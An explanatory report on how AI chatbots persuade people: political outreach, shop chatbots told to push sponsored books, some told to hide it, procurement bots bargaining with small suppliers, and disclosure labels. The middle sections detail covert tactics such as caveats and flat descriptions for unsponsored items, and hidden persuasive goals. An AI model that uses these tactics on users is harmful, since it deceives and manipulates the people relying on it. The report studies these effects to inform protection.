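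In an earlier test on the same platform, people did discuss the assistant's topic, because researchers paid them to talk with it about social media. The researchers instructed the assistant either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. It also made people less likely to believe that scientists agree social media is harmful, and part of that difference lasted eight weeks. Whether this left them better or worse informed depends on what scientists agree on, but the researchers had told the one-sided assistant not to volunteer any of the harms.

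Velez and colleagues argue that ordinary use protects voters because politics seldom comes up. They cite an Anthropic analysis that found elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude models in one week of September 2026. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent. They add that the people who do raise politics are probably the most engaged and the hardest to persuade.

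Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it applies to chatbots. Suppose a persuasive conversation moves uninterested voters by 12 points and interested voters by 6, but only 1 percent of uninterested voters have one, compared with 5 percent of interested voters. The average shift is then 0.12 points among all uninterested voters and 0.30 among all interested voters, even though each conversation moves an uninterested voter twice as far.

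The argument is weaker for people who ask a chatbot how to vote. Committed supporters have little reason to ask, so these requests may come disproportionately from people who are undecided or do not recognise the names on the ballot. Such requests are rare, but they would give a chatbot instructed to persuade an obvious opportunity to do so.

The field experiment also had few disengaged voters. About 83 percent of the participants had voted in 2024, compared with 72 percent of all registered voters in the three states where they lived, and they rated their political interest at 3.3 out of 4 on average. The researchers did not report a test of political knowledge. Their results are good evidence that stealth persuasion is inefficient, but weaker evidence about how it affects people who ignore politics.

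### When the campaign starts the conversation

Campaigns reportedly used AI to text voters before the 2026 US midterms. Because the campaign starts the conversation, a text can reach people who would never ask a chatbot about an election. The low share of political conversations on ordinary assistants is therefore weak evidence of this method's reach.

The voter still has to reply and keep replying. To recruit for the field experiment, Velez and colleagues emailed about 4.97 million registered voters and offered to pay those who took part. About 7,100, or one in 700, started the first survey. More people would presumably answer a text, which takes much less effort than joining a months-long study, but those who answered would probably still be more interested in politics than those who did not.

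In the invented example, suppose texting raises the share who have a persuasive conversation by four percentage points in both groups, to 5 percent of uninterested voters and 9 percent of interested ones. The average shift becomes 0.60 points for uninterested voters and 0.54 for interested ones, so the uninterested now move slightly further. If nearly all the extra replies came from interested voters, interested voters would still move further. The effect on the gap depends on who replies, which an experiment with paid participants cannot measure.

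A text from a campaign may also make people more suspicious than the experiments did. According to the review file, the researchers in the Lin study told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, although Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who receives a message that clearly comes from a candidate's campaign has a better clue about its motive, even if they know little about policy.

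How much this persuasion matters also depends on what is on the ballot. Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, have a full conversation. In the US presidential experiment, talking with the AI that argued for Harris raised the share of people planning to vote for her by about 2 percentage points. At that rate, the campaign would gain about 200 votes, or fewer if the effect faded before election day. If the conversations worked as well as the overt one about basic income, it would gain about 2,100. Both figures are probably too high, since people who answer a text may not talk for as long or change their minds as much as people in a paid study. Still, a gain of 2,100 could decide a close local vote, and even people who follow national politics may be novices on an obscure ballot measure.

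## Consumers and shopping chatbots

Shoppers ask chatbots about products on their own initiative, whereas a campaign has to get voters to talk about politics. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* cites an estimate that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. The paper reports two preregistered experiments on what happens when a shop instructs its chatbot to favour some products.

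### Choosing a book

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each participant chose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades and cost $7.40 on average. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others described what they wanted to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

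For each request, the chatbot found the five closest matches in the catalogue, and a computer randomly picked one to be the "sponsored" book. Sponsored books were therefore about as good as the others on average, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose the sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias.

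| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

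Replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect on shoppers' choices, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them had a very large effect. With the neutral chatbot, about 73 in 100 shoppers chose an unsponsored book. Persuasion moved at least 34 of those 73, nearly half, to a sponsored one. By comparison, in the US election experiment, talking with the AI that argued for Kamala Harris raised the share of people planning to vote for her by about 2 points. The larger effect on shoppers fits the Bayesian account, because most of them probably had no opinion of the five books beforehand and lost little by switching.

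The results did not clearly depend on the model. In the open persuasion group, the share of people choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48 percent with GPT-5.2 to 68 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. But only about 80 people used each model, and none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Telling the models to hide their persuasion made it harder to notice but also less effective. The models toned down their sales pitch, which accounts for most of the 20-point drop. They still sold far more sponsored books than the neutral chatbot did, and 85 percent of their customers noticed no bias. A shop that worries about its reputation might accept fewer sales in exchange for persuasion that is harder to notice.

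The warning and labels may have helped a little. With them, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from 15 points lower to 4 points higher. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others because the two groups took part about two weeks apart. Sixty percent of people who received the warning and saw the labels still reported no bias. The researchers suggest that these people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have expected a shop to promote its sponsored books and not considered that bias.

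### Playing down the alternatives

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers had three AI models check every book description for eleven tactics, and tested the results against human judgments. In the open persuasion group, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The chatbots were also 65 points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the shopper's tastes. Provably false praise was rare, and only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

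The chatbots described the unsponsored books less favorably. They were 55 points more likely to attach a caveat to them, such as that a book was slow or not for everyone, and 42 points more likely to give them a flat description that offered no reason to be interested. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

The researchers then looked at which tactics went with a sale, using all the conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade. Leaving out the weaker tactics and the adjustments for group and model, their estimate looks like this:

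*chance of choosing a sponsored book, in percentage points = baseline + 20.9 × caveat gap + 18.9 × flat-description gap + 11.8 × personalisation gap*

Each gap is 0 if the chatbot treats both kinds of book alike. The caveat gap is 1 if the chatbot attaches a caveat to every unsponsored book and no sponsored ones. If it attaches caveats to half of the unsponsored books and no sponsored ones, the gap is 0.5, which is associated with about 10 more points.

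Praise did not predict sales, but this is weak evidence that praise doesn't work, because the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book and there were few conversations without praise to compare. The chatbots also chose their tactics in response to each shopper, so they may have used some tactics more often with shoppers who were already easy to persuade. An experiment that randomly assigned the tactics could settle whether playing down the alternatives really works better.

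A chatbot that favors sponsored products is a particular problem for buyers who don't know the alternatives. Suppose a first-time buyer asks a shop's chatbot for a camera, and it shows her five. It writes a warm paragraph about the sponsored one and describes the best of the others as "an entry-level camera with a standard lens". The description is true, but it leaves out that this camera focuses much faster than the sponsored one. An expert who knows this will notice the omission, but the novice will probably just think the camera sounds dull.

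Ordinary scepticism can mislead a novice shopper. When each seller describes his own camera, she has good reason to treat missing information as a bad sign. But when one chatbot describes all five cameras and earns more from one of them, what it leaves out about the others reveals little about their quality. If she still treats missing information as a bad sign, she may reject the camera she should have bought.

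Flat descriptions were hard to identify even for people looking for them. Two of the researchers independently classified 75 descriptions, with the original catalogue text for comparison. They agreed on whether a description was flat 84 percent of the time, the lowest rate for any of the eleven tactics. The participants had another disadvantage, since the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online, where a careful shopper at home could read a few reviews.

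People who noticed bias were good at locating it. In the group exposed to open persuasion, 80 percent of the books these people named were sponsored, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. For most people, then, the difficulty was suspecting the chatbot at all. But those who became suspicious may have been unusually attentive or have known some of the books, so a hint that the chatbot was biased might not help others as much.

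### Were the buyers worse off?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or exchange it for $1. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let everyone make the choice again.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 30.3% | 27.0% |
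| Chatbot tried to persuade | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with instructions to hide it | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People who used a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, and perhaps slightly more often. They were about as confident that the book suited them, and they rated the experience as highly as people who used the neutral chatbot. The researchers conclude that the models genuinely convinced people instead of pushing them into choices they didn't want.

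The persuasion may not have harmed these shoppers. All five books were close matches from a list of popular titles, so a reader who got the second-best one may have lost very little. She might even have enjoyed a book she would otherwise have skipped.

But the $1 test would miss many losses, because it registers one only when a reader values her best match at more than $1 and the sponsored book at less. A reader who values them at $5 and $2 would keep either book, so the test would miss her $3 loss. A reader who values them at 80 cents and 20 cents would take the dollar either way, so it would also miss her 60-cent loss. About two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, which suggests that many of them did not care much about the choice.

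The persuasion may also have affected the test. A chatbot that tells someone why she will love a book probably raises the lowest price she would accept for it, whether or not she will love it. Asking people again after they had read the book would be a better test, though they still could not know how the alternatives would have turned out, as with an unnecessary camera repair.

The explanation did change some minds. In the group that met open persuasion, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book exchanged it for the dollar, and 5 people switched the other way. With the search page, the numbers were 10 and 5. The number of people choosing the book fell just as much among those who had seen the warning and labels. Some people may have realised that they did not want the book, while others may have rejected a book they would have enjoyed because they disliked being manipulated, and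 the test cannot distinguish between these reasons.

Shoppers in a real store could lose more. These participants did not spend their own money, and the sponsored books were no more expensive or worse than the rest. A shop has a reason to promote the products with the highest margins. If a sponsored camera is worth $60 less to shoppers than the best alternative at the same price, and persuasion makes 34 percent of them switch to it from that alternative, the average loss is about $20 per shopper. Advertisers might instead promote products to people who are likely to want them, which could make the persuasion more effective but less costly to shoppers.

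### Did novices follow the chatbot more?

The book experiments did not compare experts with novices. None of the preregistered hypotheses concerned what participants knew, and the researchers leave the role of AI literacy to future work. Two thirds of the participants read at least two books a month, and three quarters used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Their choices suggest that regularly reading and using AI does not fully protect people from persuasion, but the experiments had no comparison group of occasional readers.

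Someone who reads three thrillers a month can still be a novice about the five the chatbot finds, since she may never have heard of any of them. She would probably need to know something about a particular book, not just the genre, to notice that the chatbot has undersold it. A better measure of expertise here would be how many of the five titles a participant already recognised.

Even with such a measure, the experiments were too small to detect a moderate difference. The estimate that persuasion moved 34 percent of shoppers has a standard error of 3.3 points. If the sample were split into two equal groups, the difference in effect between them would have a standard error twice as large, 6.6 points. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 18 points. Persuasion would have to move, for example, 43 percent of novices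 and 25 percent of experts.

Studies of financial advice come closer to measuring knowledge, but they also have limitations. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated recommendation and could revise their portfolio. About 37 percent of the difference between the recommendations passed through to the final portfolios. For example, if the recommended shares in risky funds had differed by 40 percentage points, the final shares would have differed by about 15 points.

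Four in five participants revised their portfolios, and 95 percent of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference, whereas facts and evidence accounted for much of the persuasion in the political experiments. The two sets of portfolios offered similar returns for their risk, so neither recommendation was clearly worse, but a saver could still end up with more risk than suits her, and a novice may be less able to tell when this has happened. The main results are averages across all 400 people, so they do not show whether those who knew less about investing moved further.

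*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), a survey experiment with 285 American adults, measured financial literacy with three standard questions. The average score was 2.66 out of 3, so at least 66 percent of participants must have answered all three correctly. A test this easy leaves few novices to compare with the rest, and it can't distinguish someone who understands the basics from a professional.

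In the same survey, only 38 percent of participants rated their financial literacy as high or very high, so more than a quarter of the sample had a perfect score but did not rate themselves that highly. Some of the self-described "beginners" in the stock-ranking experiment may likewise have underrated their knowledge.

*I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) studied digital advisers that adapt to novices and experts, in an experiment with 251 people. It found that the usefulness of extra information depended on its type, especially for novices. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people who know little about a product struggle to judge its technical features and often rely on other people's opinions, such as customer reviews. That could make them more vulnerable to a tactic seen in the book experiments, where chatbots cited popularity as a reason to choose a book 33 points more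 often when the book was sponsored. But the laptop experiment studied how to explain products well, not how to steer people towards one of them.

None of these studies shows whether a shopping chatbot steers novices more than it steers experts. The stock-ranking experiment comes closest, but its result was inconclusive. The studies also don't cover insurance, medical purchases or first-time buyers, where a bad choice can cost far more than an e-book.

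Insurance would suit such an experiment well. Researchers could test what people know about deductibles and exclusions, then have a chatbot promote a policy that costs $200 a year more than another with identical cover. Anyone who chose the promoted policy would lose $200 a year, whatever their tastes. Age would be a poor substitute for the knowledge test, because older people may have bought more insurance than younger people but used chatbots less.

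### Advertising in chatbots by late 2026

OpenAI began showing ads to some American users of ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that only adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan would see them. The company promised to label ads, keep them visually separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. During the test, it kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

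OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that the company aims for $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. The paper on the book experiments also cites reports of ads in Google's AI search summaries.

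If ChatGPT's answers stay independent, these ads resemble the neutral chatbot that listed sponsored books first more than the one that tried to persuade. The neutral chatbot had only a small effect. The resemblance is loose, because the sponsored books were unlabeled and appeared among the chatbot's own recommendations. OpenAI also selects its ads using the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, wider information from their use of ChatGPT, which is an advantage the book listings lacked.

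ChatGPT users on the Plus or Pro plans don't see the ads, and Free users can turn them off only by accepting fewer messages a day. If Plus and Pro subscribers also tend to know more about the products they shop for, novices will see more of the ads, but OpenAI has not addressed this in its announcements.

A newer ad format is much closer to persuasion by conversation. In September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The format lets users click an ad to chat with an agent sponsored by a business. The conversations are labeled and separate from ChatGPT's own answers, and the test involved selected advertisers in the United States, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*. Advertisers can give the agent instructions and a product list, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens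 a conversation* (2026).

In the book experiments, the closest match is the group that saw a warning and labels, and 55.5 percent of that group still chose a sponsored book. Someone who clicks on a camera maker's ad has a clearer idea of whom the agent works for than those participants did, and may already want one of that company's cameras. But a single company's agent can leave out the alternatives instead of playing them down. OpenAI describes users telling the agent what matters to them and asking follow-up questions. A first-time buyer who does this is likely to reveal her inexperience, giving the seller's agent the kind of clue that a camera seller could use to charge novices more.

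## Small suppliers facing automated buyers

When a small firm sells to a large company, the AI usually works for the buyer. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), AI agents were negotiating terms and closing deals at scale for corporate purchasing departments by July 2026. The person negotiating for the supplier may be its owner, who has six employees and signs one such contract a year.

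### How an automated negotiation runs

Large companies normally negotiate only with their major suppliers. These are typically 20 percent of a company's suppliers but receive 80 percent of its procurement budget, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which draws on three years of research at dozens of organisations. The rest, called tail-end suppliers, generally got a standard contract that they could take or leave.

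Pactum, a company whose customers include Walmart, sells software that negotiates with tail-end suppliers by chat. Kahn (2021) describes the process in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*. The buyer first sets targets for price, delivery, payment dates and other terms, along with the trade-offs it would accept and the limits the software must not cross. The chatbot then asks each supplier questions that reveal its priorities, and looks for the deal worth most to the buyer that would still satisfy the supplier. A person at the supplier answers and can make counteroffers.

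One system can run 2,000 of these negotiations at once. If a supplier asks for something outside the limits, the software passes the case to the buyer's staff, according to Pactum's *Capture savings*. Companies differ in how much they let the AI decide. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a person approves the final agreement at Maersk, the Danish shipping company, while Walmart lets AI agree on some terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval.

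Suppose a firm sells a retailer $100,000 worth of cardboard boxes a year and waits 60 days for each payment. It borrows at 15 percent interest to cover the wait, while the retailer can borrow at 5 percent. Getting paid 30 days sooner would free about $8,200 of the firm's money (100,000 × 30/365) and save it $1,230 a year in interest. Paying sooner would cost the retailer only $410. The retailer's chatbot therefore offers earlier payment in exchange for a discount:

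| Discount | Supplier's yearly gain | Retailer's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $730 | $90 |
| 1.0% | $230 | $590 |
| 1.5% | −$270 | $1,090 |

An experienced supplier can work out that earlier payment is worth $1,230 to her, but she can't see the retailer's figure of $410, so she doesn't know that it would settle for a discount of half a percent. A novice may not know even his own figure. If he is short of cash, he may agree to a 1.5 percent discount and lose money.

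The retailer can compare replies from many suppliers and look back at earlier deals, while each supplier sees only its own replies and deals. Martin Rand, a co-founder of Pactum, told Kahn that the system tries different tactics and improves with each negotiation. Revilla and Saenz report that the AI at Maersk got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier.

Maersk also uses an automated request for quotes, in which a supplier enters a price and sees a green, amber or red light for how competitive it is, but never the target price that Maersk's staff have set. MIT Sloan Management Review notes that Maersk uses this process even when only one viable supplier exists. That supplier might see a red light and cut its price, unaware that it has no rivals.

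### Where the published figures come from

Nearly all the figures on these deployments come from Pactum or its customers. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* takes several from a Pactum press release. Fox Business's *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats others from a Bloomberg report on Walmart.

| Figure | Original source | Reported by |
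|---|---|---|
| Walmart's chatbot reached a deal with 68% of suppliers | Pactum | PYMNTS |
| Walmart saved 3% on average | Pactum | PYMNTS, Fox Business |
| Walmart saved 7% to 10% on average | Not stated, in a study that interviewed Walmart managers | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| A customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability per deal | Pactum | Kahn |
| About 75% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person | Walmart, through Bloomberg | Fox Business |
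| 83% of Walmart's suppliers found the chatbot easy to use | Pactum | PYMNTS |
| 67% found it easy to use, and 83% liked being able to counteroffer | A 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article with a Walmart co-author | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Maersk saved 7% to 8% compared with manual negotiation | Apparently Maersk | MIT Sloan Management Review |

The estimates of Walmart's savings may differ because they cover different years, countries or types of contract. The two versions of the 83 percent figure can't both be right if they come from the same survey. The Maersk estimate covers $1 billion of yearly spending and every kind of automated negotiation, including the online auctions Maersk has run since 2009, so it is weak evidence about Pactum's chatbot. It also comes with no deal rate or supplier survey. *Can AI Negotiate The Best Freight Rates?* (Pulley, 2022) reports that Maersk's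 investment arm also put money into Pactum. Pactum itself has a financial interest in large savings, since one of its 2021 pricing plans gave it a quarter of a customer's first-year gains.

Walmart's suppliers received earlier payment, better termination terms or a chance to sell more in return for their concessions, so they did not necessarily lose as much as Walmart saved. But a price cut with nothing in return could hurt a small firm badly. If the box maker keeps 5 percent of its $100,000 in sales as profit, a 3 percent price cut takes $3,000 of that $5,000.

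The deal rate also leaves out what happened to the other 32 percent of suppliers. They may have kept their old terms or lost the business.

### What satisfaction measures

The 75 percent figure measures how suppliers preferred to negotiate, and they may have liked the chatbot for being quick or available at night. The box maker who gives a 1 percent discount ends up $230 better off and has good reason to be pleased, but he can't see that he might have had $730. The chatbot also repeats back what people write so that they feel listened to, a tactic Pactum borrowed from a former FBI negotiator. Suppliers who gave up or lost their contracts may not have answered a survey.

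Suppliers' feelings do bear some relation to their terms, however. Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, ran three experiments in which people played a supplier and a ChatGPT-based chatbot played the buyer. With a competitive style, the chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms, and reached agreement faster. With a collaborative style, people trusted it more, were happier with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again. The people who felt better had also given less away. But the chatbot's manner changed along with the terms, so the experiments can't separate their effects on how people felt. A buyer might combine a friendly manner with a strict price limit and get the discount while keeping suppliers satisfied.

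Two of the experiments used business students in a laboratory, and the third used professional negotiators online. The researchers set out to compare negotiating styles, not levels of experience. Because the settings differed, a difference between the students' and professionals' results might not be due to experience.

### Suppliers who quoted prices to a chatbot

In a field experiment on real suppliers, a chatbot got worse prices than human buyers until it signalled that it was comparing offers. Cui, Li and Zhang, in *AI and Procurement*, worked with a Chinese trading company that was buying car accessories on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace. Male buyers, female buyers and a chatbot asked just under 4,000 suppliers for prices. In one part of the experiment, suppliers also received a message explaining that an algorithm was analysing suppliers and selecting those with the lowest prices.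 EmoryBusiness' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence* gives the average discounts:

| Buyer | Without the smart algorithm | With the smart algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 18.01% | 22.57% |
| Women | 19.15% | 18.76% |
| Men | 20.96% | 21.04% |

For an item listed at 100 yuan, the chatbot's average price fell from about 82 yuan to 77, while human buyers' prices barely changed. Cui suggests that suppliers assumed the plain chatbot had no market expertise and couldn't make decisions. They treated it much as a camera seller might treat a first-time buyer, so here the automated buyer overpaid.

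Suppliers cut their prices after the message told them that they were competing, although it gave them no new facts about their products or costs. The algorithm did compare suppliers in this case, but a supplier who can't see the other quotes would have trouble telling a true message from a bluff. The experiment compared types of buyer, so it doesn't show whether inexperienced suppliers cut their prices more than experienced ones. The chatbot only asked for quotes, whereas Pactum's also bargains.

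### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

In an experiment at the University of Osaka, people accepted low offers from an AI about as often as from other people. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 participants, mostly students, play ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points. The first player proposes a split, which the second player can accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refuses the counteroffer, she makes a final offer, and if the second player refuses that, both get nothing. Each refusal multiplies the first player's eventual points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

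If both players care only about points, we can find the best opening offer by working backward from the last stage. There, the first player could keep all 100 points, which two delays would reduce to 36. To avoid that stage, the second player would have to offer him 60 points, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. She would keep 40, which one delay reduces to 16, since 40 × 0.4 = 16. The first player can therefore open by offering 16 and keep 84.

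Almost nobody opened that low. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. The AI offered 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers, so it gave up most of the advantage of going first. People accepted 85.3 percent of offers below 50 from humans and 86.0 percent of those from the AI. A person who refuses 40 can't end up with more, because even a counteroffer that gave her all 100 points would be worth only 40 after the delay. People who refused the AI's low offers therefore gave up points to reject a split they disliked.

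In another version, where the AI's earnings could determine another participant's payment, people accepted 97.6 percent of the AI's low offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that people accepted more because refusing might hurt a human. But the researchers had told participants only that their *own* payment might depend on the AI's earnings, so participants may have accepted more out of self-interest.

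This game leaves out most of what puts a small supplier at a disadvantage. In the game, both sides know that there are 100 points to divide and how much each loses from delay, while the box maker doesn't know what earlier payment costs the retailer. The researchers found that 86 percent of participants used ChatGPT regularly, but that measures familiarity with AI, not bargaining experience. A company would presumably also instruct its AI to bargain harder than GPT-5.4 did here.

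Fu and colleagues summarise two studies that are closer to the supplier's problem. In Chen and Huang (2026), people played retailers and bargained with AI suppliers over price and quantity. The results mostly resembled those between humans, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and could only exchange structured offers. Being able to talk may therefore help the human side, which would favour chatbots over forms with coloured lights. Shen and Jin (2024) used hypothetical consumer negotiations and found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, which is a reason to expect a wider gap between experts and novices, though social background is a poor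 stand-in for bargaining experience.

### A first chance to bargain

Automated negotiation may still be better for small suppliers than what it replaced. Most of Walmart's tail-end suppliers welcomed the chance to negotiate with the retailer for the first time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The box maker's old contract wasted money every year because the firm was borrowing at 15 percent to lend to a retailer that could borrow at 5 percent. A chatbot can renegotiate a $100,000 contract like this one, which none of the retailer's employees had time to fix.

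Other small suppliers used to benefit from being ignored. *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, 鲍奕龙's Chinese account of an October 2026 podcast, reports that Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement-agent start-up Lio, said companies without AI agents don't care about purchases under $50,000. He described sending a large company a $40,000 bill as a "hack" for start-ups, because the company may have nobody free to haggle over it. Lio's agent now haggles automatically, and Keil argues that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk for the buyer, since the alternative was not to negotiate at all. Automation can therefore hurt suppliers that once named their own price, even though it can help those that had to accept a standard contract.

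A standard contract also protected novices, just as a single posted price protected the camera buyers, because everyone got the same terms however well they bargained. Suppose two box makers with identical contracts now negotiate with the chatbot. The experienced one gives a 0.5 percent discount and gains $730. If the novice gives 1 percent, he gains $230, so both are better off but there is now a $500 gap between them. If he gives 1.5 percent, the gap is $1,000 and he is worse off than under the old contract.

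### What the law covers

Small suppliers have less legal protection than shoppers. The European Union's main laws on unfair contract terms and misleading sales practices protect consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A small supplier is acting within its trade, so these laws don't cover it, even if its owner knows as little about contracts as a typical shopper.

Food suppliers are better protected. The EU's 2019 directive on unfair trading practices covers suppliers of farm and food products with a turnover of up to €350 million when they sell to buyers in a higher size band. It bans buyers from taking more than 30 days to pay for perishable food, changing key terms unilaterally, or threatening to retaliate against a supplier that uses its rights. It allows some other practices, such as charging a supplier for advertising, if both sides clearly agreed to them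 beforehand. A chatbot could get that agreement from thousands of suppliers in a week. The directive also doesn't require buyers to pay a fair price.

Australia's law on unfair contract terms protects small businesses in every industry, but it applies only to standard-form contracts and doesn't let courts review the upfront price. A contract can still count as standard-form if the supplier only chose from options the buyer had set, as may happen in some chatbot negotiations. Revilla and Saenz recommend that companies set rules on disclosing their use of AI and on how they use each other's data, especially because regulation of deals between businesses may be less well defined.

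### Data that would reveal a wider gap

A large buyer could test whether automation widens the gap by introducing it gradually. Suppose a retailer has 2,000 tail-end suppliers, half of them experienced negotiators. It randomly chooses half of each group to negotiate with the chatbot and keeps the rest on the standard contract for a year. If the value of suppliers' terms has a standard deviation of 3 percent of the contract, the estimated difference between the chatbot's effects on novices and experts would have a standard error of 4 × 3/√2000, or about 0.27 percentage points. The retailer would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 points, which is $750 a year for the box maker.

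In the study, the retailer would have to put a dollar value on payment dates and termination rights as well as the price, and include suppliers who refused a deal or lost their contracts. Pactum advertises that its system records every offer, counteroffer and decision, so its customers should already have much of this data. They would mainly have to add a short survey of each supplier's bargaining experience and borrowing costs. The study should also run for several rounds, because an AI that gets better prices from the same supplier each time could turn a small first-year gap into a large one. If suppliers start using their own AI agents, the survey would have to cover those too.

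## What labels and warnings change

One way to protect people from a persuasive chatbot is to require the company or campaign behind it to disclose that it is an AI (identity disclosure) or what it has been instructed to achieve (intent disclosure). Laws on chatbots mostly require identity disclosure, but intent disclosure has worked much better in experiments.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

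*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two in a preregistered experiment with 1,500 UK adults. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their support again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide its goal.

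All participants talked to the same chatbot, but the labeling differed by group. One group saw no label. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner throughout it. A third saw a longer version of the card, which stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

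| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference. Adjusted for people's starting views, its estimated effect was 0.06 points (90 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 2.1). Adding the chatbot's purpose and instructions reduced the shift in people's views by 6.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies.

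Participants had little to learn from the label, because 98 percent of those who saw no label already knew they had talked with an AI. Nearly 30 percent of them falsely remembered seeing one. The label was hard to miss, and 98 percent of those shown it recalled it afterwards.

AI labels can fail to reduce persuasion even when they tell people something new. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Only 31 percent of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it, compared with 95 percent of those who saw an AI label. Both groups were about equally persuaded, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 2.0 points. However, the label described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have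 made the message more credible.

Labels seem to matter more for pictures than for written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. This may be because a photograph is evidence of an event only if someone was there to take it, while an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it.

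Knowing the chatbot's purpose made people more likely to argue back. In the UK experiment, 15.5 percent of those who had read the instructions openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 7.5 percent of those who had seen only the label. Those who had read the instructions also reported silently counterarguing more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not clearly angrier. This is what the persuasion knowledge model predicts. However, the researchers asked about counterarguing only after measuring opinions, so they can't show that it caused the resistance.

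Some of the protection was lost because people forgot or never took in the information on the card. Only 79 percent of those given the card recalled the chatbot's purpose. If the card had no effect on the rest, its effect on those who recalled the purpose was about 8.6 points.

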